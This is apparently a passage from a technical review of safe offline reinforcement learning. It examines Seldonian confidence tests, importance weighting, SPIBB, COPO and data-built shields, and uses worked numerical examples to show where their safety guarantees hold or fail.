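The split matters because a program that searches through many policies will find some that look safe by luck. If 100 unsafe policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. For the same reason, a user can't keep submitting new candidates to the same test data until one passes. Testing ten candidates at 0.5% each would keep the total risk to at most 5%, but each would then need 2,944 episodes instead of 1,665.

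Student's t-test needs far fewer episodes because it uses the observed variation in cost. With a standard deviation of 10, about 32 episodes would be enough. However, the test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, and this assumption can fail badly when accidents are rare. Suppose a policy commits exactly 7 violations in 95% of laps and 100 in the rest, for an average of 11.65. There is a 19% chance that 32 test laps include none with 100 violations, in which case the policy passes. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

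### When the test episodes come from another policy

In the offline setting, nobody has driven with the candidate policy, so the test has to use laps from the behaviour policy. The usual correction multiplies each lap's cost by its importance weight, the ratio of probabilities introduced with COptiDICE. If the weights can reach 10, a weighted cost can range from 0 to 1,000, which makes Hoeffding's margin ten times wider.

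| Test episodes | Bound from the candidate's own episodes | Bound with weights up to 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 45.7 |
| 2,000 | 9.7 | 34.4 |
| 200,000 | 7.3 | 9.7 |

A maximum weight of 10 is also optimistic for long episodes. Over 200 steps, the weight reaches 10 if the candidate makes each recorded action about 1.2% more likely on average.

The test is least likely to approve a careful policy when the recorded drivers are reckless, because the weights are then larger. If one recorded lap in ten is careful and the candidate always drives carefully, each careful lap has a weight of 10. If only one in a hundred is careful, the weight is 100, and the candidate needs about 16.6 million recorded laps to pass with an average of 7.

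If the data lack some of the candidate's behaviour, the test can approve a dangerous policy. Suppose the candidate cuts across a verge in half its laps, at a cost of 20 each, and its other laps cost 4 each. Its true average cost is 12. If no recorded driver ever crossed the verge, the weighted estimate includes only the other laps and comes to half of 4, or 2. More data of the same kind would increase confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

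To err on the side of caution, the test can instead estimate the average of $100-C$ and subtract a lower bound on that average from 100. The missing laps then count as if they had the maximum cost, so the estimated cost is 52 and the candidate fails.

Thomas and colleagues used a relative constraint, like WSAC's guarantee, in their reinforcement learning experiment. The algorithm had to avoid increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with an initial policy for dosing insulin before meals. They ran 200 trials on a detailed simulation of human metabolism. A standard algorithm often chose policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

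This is encouraging, but each recorded history covered only one day. A day involves few insulin decisions, so there were few ratios to multiply, which probably kept the weights manageable. The paper's supplement also describes the algorithm as quasi-Seldonian, so its guarantee was approximate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test outside control tasks. Its method also splits the data and returns "no solution found" when it can't establish safety with enough confidence.

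### Improving on a known policy

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods for finding a policy that is no worse than the behaviour policy on any of several objectives, such as reward and safety.

One method uses importance weights and a separate test set, and divides the permitted failure probability among the objectives. With two objectives and a 10% total, each test is allowed a 5% chance of error. As published, the method's optimisation problem applies the tests to every policy it considers. The stated confidence holds only if the method tests a single final policy or corrects for testing many.

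The other method, based on SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), works with a finite list of states and actions. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then looks for improvements under two conditions:

- In every state, the new policy must be at least as good as the behaviour policy on each objective, according to the estimated model.
- The policy can change its action probabilities only slightly where the data are sparse. The sum of these changes, each multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, must be at most $\epsilon$.

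The proof shows that no objective can worsen by more than $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. For a cost of at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, $v_{\max}$ is 100. Even with $\epsilon=0.01$, the smallest setting in the main experiments, the bound is then 100, which is the whole range of possible costs.

The method worked much better than this bound suggests. Satija and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random grids with pits, using between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. With suitable settings, fewer than the permitted 10% of learned policies were worse than the behaviour policy on either objective. The SPIBB-based method usually improved reward more when they tuned its settings. The task had a limit of two steps in pits, but the failure rate did not measure whether policies met it.

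They also tried the methods on records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and the other discouraged treatments clinicians had rarely used. In 722 of the 750 patient states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, while two policies from the SPIBB-based method did so in 93 and 134.

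The survival-only policy had an off-policy estimated survival score of about 98, compared with 65 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. Such estimates are least reliable for treatments that are rare in the records. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use on patients.

An upper bound on the recorded drivers' cost turns the relative guarantee into an absolute one. Suppose that cost is at most 13 with high confidence, the model predicts a reduction of 5, and the allowance for model error is 1. The new policy's cost is then at most 9, which meets a threshold of 10. If the drivers' cost is at most 40 and the predicted reduction is 25, the same allowance gives a bound of 16, which exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm returns no solution. In practice, a policy that departs further from the recorded behaviour would also tend to need a larger allowance.

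### Constrained Offline Policy Optimization

Constrained Offline Policy Optimization (COPO) calculates an upper confidence bound as part of training, without a separate test set. Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, start with a policy that maximises reward and ignores cost. COPO then looks for the nearest policy that meets the threshold:

$$\min_\pi\;D(d^\pi,d^R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar J_c(\pi)\le\bar\kappa .$$

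$d^\pi$ describes how often the new policy visits each state-action pair, $d^R$ describes the same for the reward-maximising policy, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The cost and threshold are averages per step. For example, if the fastest driving policy breaks the limit at only one bend, the nearest safe policy might slow down there and drive almost the same way everywhere else.

Like COptiDICE, COPO estimates cost with one weight for each state and action, and it gets its confidence bound from the same kind of worst-case reweighting. The bound covers the sum of cost and distance from the reward-maximising policy, so it is a loose bound on cost alone when that policy is very unsafe and COPO has to move far from it.

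COPO can use the same data for training and for the bound because its theorem covers every policy and estimate the search could produce. This requires a larger margin. A setting $\xi$ controls how far the data can be reweighted. The usual value for 95% confidence, about 3.84, is justified only as the amount of data grows without limit. In the finite-sample theorem, the upper bound on the failure probability is at least $6e^{-\xi/18}$. At $\xi=3.84$ this is nearly 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% requires $\xi$ to be at least 86, even before including the terms for the size of the function classes.

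The theorem also assumes a finite concentrability coefficient, so it does not cover a policy that brakes at a bend where no recorded driver braked.

Polosky and colleagues compared COPO with the method of Le, Voloshin and Yue on a five-by-five grid. The data were 1,000 random trajectories of up to 250 steps, which cover such a small grid very well. Both methods met all five cost limits, but COPO averaged 0.90 reward per step and the older method averaged 0.82. On a two-legged robot with a speed limit, the older method's cost was 10.4% higher than COPO's. These results suggest that COPO finds good policies, but they do not measure how often its confidence bound holds.

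### Building a shield from data

The tests above accept or reject a whole policy. A shield instead removes individual actions that have not been shown to be safe enough, and the policy chooses among the rest. Most shields require a known model of how actions lead to danger. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset.

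Their method needs a finite list of states, with labels for the unsafe states and the target states. It also needs to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For every possible transition, it estimates the probability from the data and puts an interval around the estimate.
2. For every action, it calculates the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards.
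3. It allows the action only if the resulting risk of failure is below a threshold $\theta$.
4. It improves the behaviour policy using only allowed actions. Where the data are sparse, it keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities after removing the blocked actions.

The half-width of each interval is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state and $\delta_T$ is the total permitted failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. A grid with 64 cells, four moves and three possible outcomes per move has up to 768 transitions. With a total failure probability of 10%, the half-width is 0.69 for an action recorded ten times, 0.22 for 100 times and 0.07 for 1,000 times.

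Suppose 5 of 100 recorded attempts at a move ended in a hole. The interval around this frequency extends to 27%, so a shield with $\theta=0.2$ may have to block the move. If 50 of 1,000 attempts ended in a hole, the interval extends only to 12%, and the shield can allow the move if the route after it is safe enough.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the dataset, every allowed action has a true risk of at most $\theta$ if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be safe. (Strictly, the inequality they use applies to the observed frequency, whereas their program also mixes in prior counts, so the stated confidence is not exact.)

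The guarantee doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode, because the shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent can leave by a safe route or take a shortcut that fails 1% of the time and otherwise returns it to the same place. With $\theta=0.02$, the shield allows both actions at every step. An agent that tries the shortcut 200 times has an 87% chance of failure.

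Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by tracking how much of the allowed risk remains. With a budget of 2%, their shield would allow the shortcut twice and then block it. They prove that, with high confidence, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk of the whole episode within the budget. But their experiments used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and a fixed dataset can't supply samples on demand. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not construct a shield. Shields that ignored uncertainty in the estimated probabilities often failed to meet the safety requirement.

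Scarce data is also a problem for Galesloot and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that every state has at least one action below the risk threshold. If a state has none, their program allows the least risky action and any others close to it in risk. The theorem does not cover this fallback, which the program probably needs most often with small datasets because they produce wide intervals.

Tests of the shield covered four problems, with 1,000 runs each: random decision problems with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states. The shield improved results most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the overall average without the shield at every dataset size. On the slippery grid with little data, shielded policies typically stayed out of the holes but did not reach the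 goal.

These results are indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers infer it from average reward. Only unsafe states have a negative reward, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters them, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too. For example, an agent that earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into a hole could average 0.8 while falling in 10% of episodes.

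### Checks on CDT

The closest published check on CDT is the calibration method in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which tries different pairs of targets in the real environment. Safe-CDT also derives safety bounds for adjusting targets while the policy is in use. No published work appears to apply a Seldonian test on held-out recordings, or a shield built from data, to CDT.

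The calibration method corrects for testing many pairs. With 100 possible pairs and a 5% total failure probability, its upper estimate of cost in the tenth round is about five standard deviations above the predicted cost, so a prediction of 7 violations with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an upper estimate of 9.5. The method moves to a new pair only if a pair already judged safe has an upper estimate that is within the threshold after adding an allowance for the distance between the two pairs.

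*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the need for a safe starting pair of targets as a mild assumption because a user can choose low ones. But *Certified Safety Curation* found no safe cost target for CDT on the Goal and Button tasks, which the first paper's calibration experiments did not include. The first paper also acknowledges that a few deployments may be unsafe, because its guarantee is probabilistic and its statistical model may be inaccurate.

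Testing CDT on recordings alone would be difficult. *CORMA* notes that CDT's Gaussian policy depends on the last $K$ steps, so a program would have to replay each recorded lap to calculate how likely CDT was to choose the same actions. It would also need to know how likely the recorded drivers were to choose them, and the recordings may come from an unknown mixture of drivers.

Even with known probabilities, small differences between the action distributions compound over a lap. Suppose each action is a single number drawn from a Gaussian, and CDT's Gaussian has the same spread as the drivers' but a mean that differs by a fifth of a standard deviation at every step. Over 200 steps, the average squared weight is $e^{200\times0.2^2}=e^8$, or about 2,981. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 10,000 recorded laps would then be worth about three laps driven by CDT. The ratio of the two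 Gauss
densities is also unbounded, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply without further changes.

A shield built from data would need a finite description of the robot's continuous positions and speeds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow infinitely many states if a finite summary contains everything relevant to safety, but someone would have to supply that summary for each robot.

Running CDT itself in a simulator is simpler, but benchmark tests use too few episodes for a useful Hoeffding bound. With the original CDT experiment's 20 episodes per policy, the 95% bound would be about 27 violations above the measured average, even if no episode could have more than 100 violations. A user could run a few thousand episodes, but the result would apply only to that simulator, that trained network and that pair of targets.
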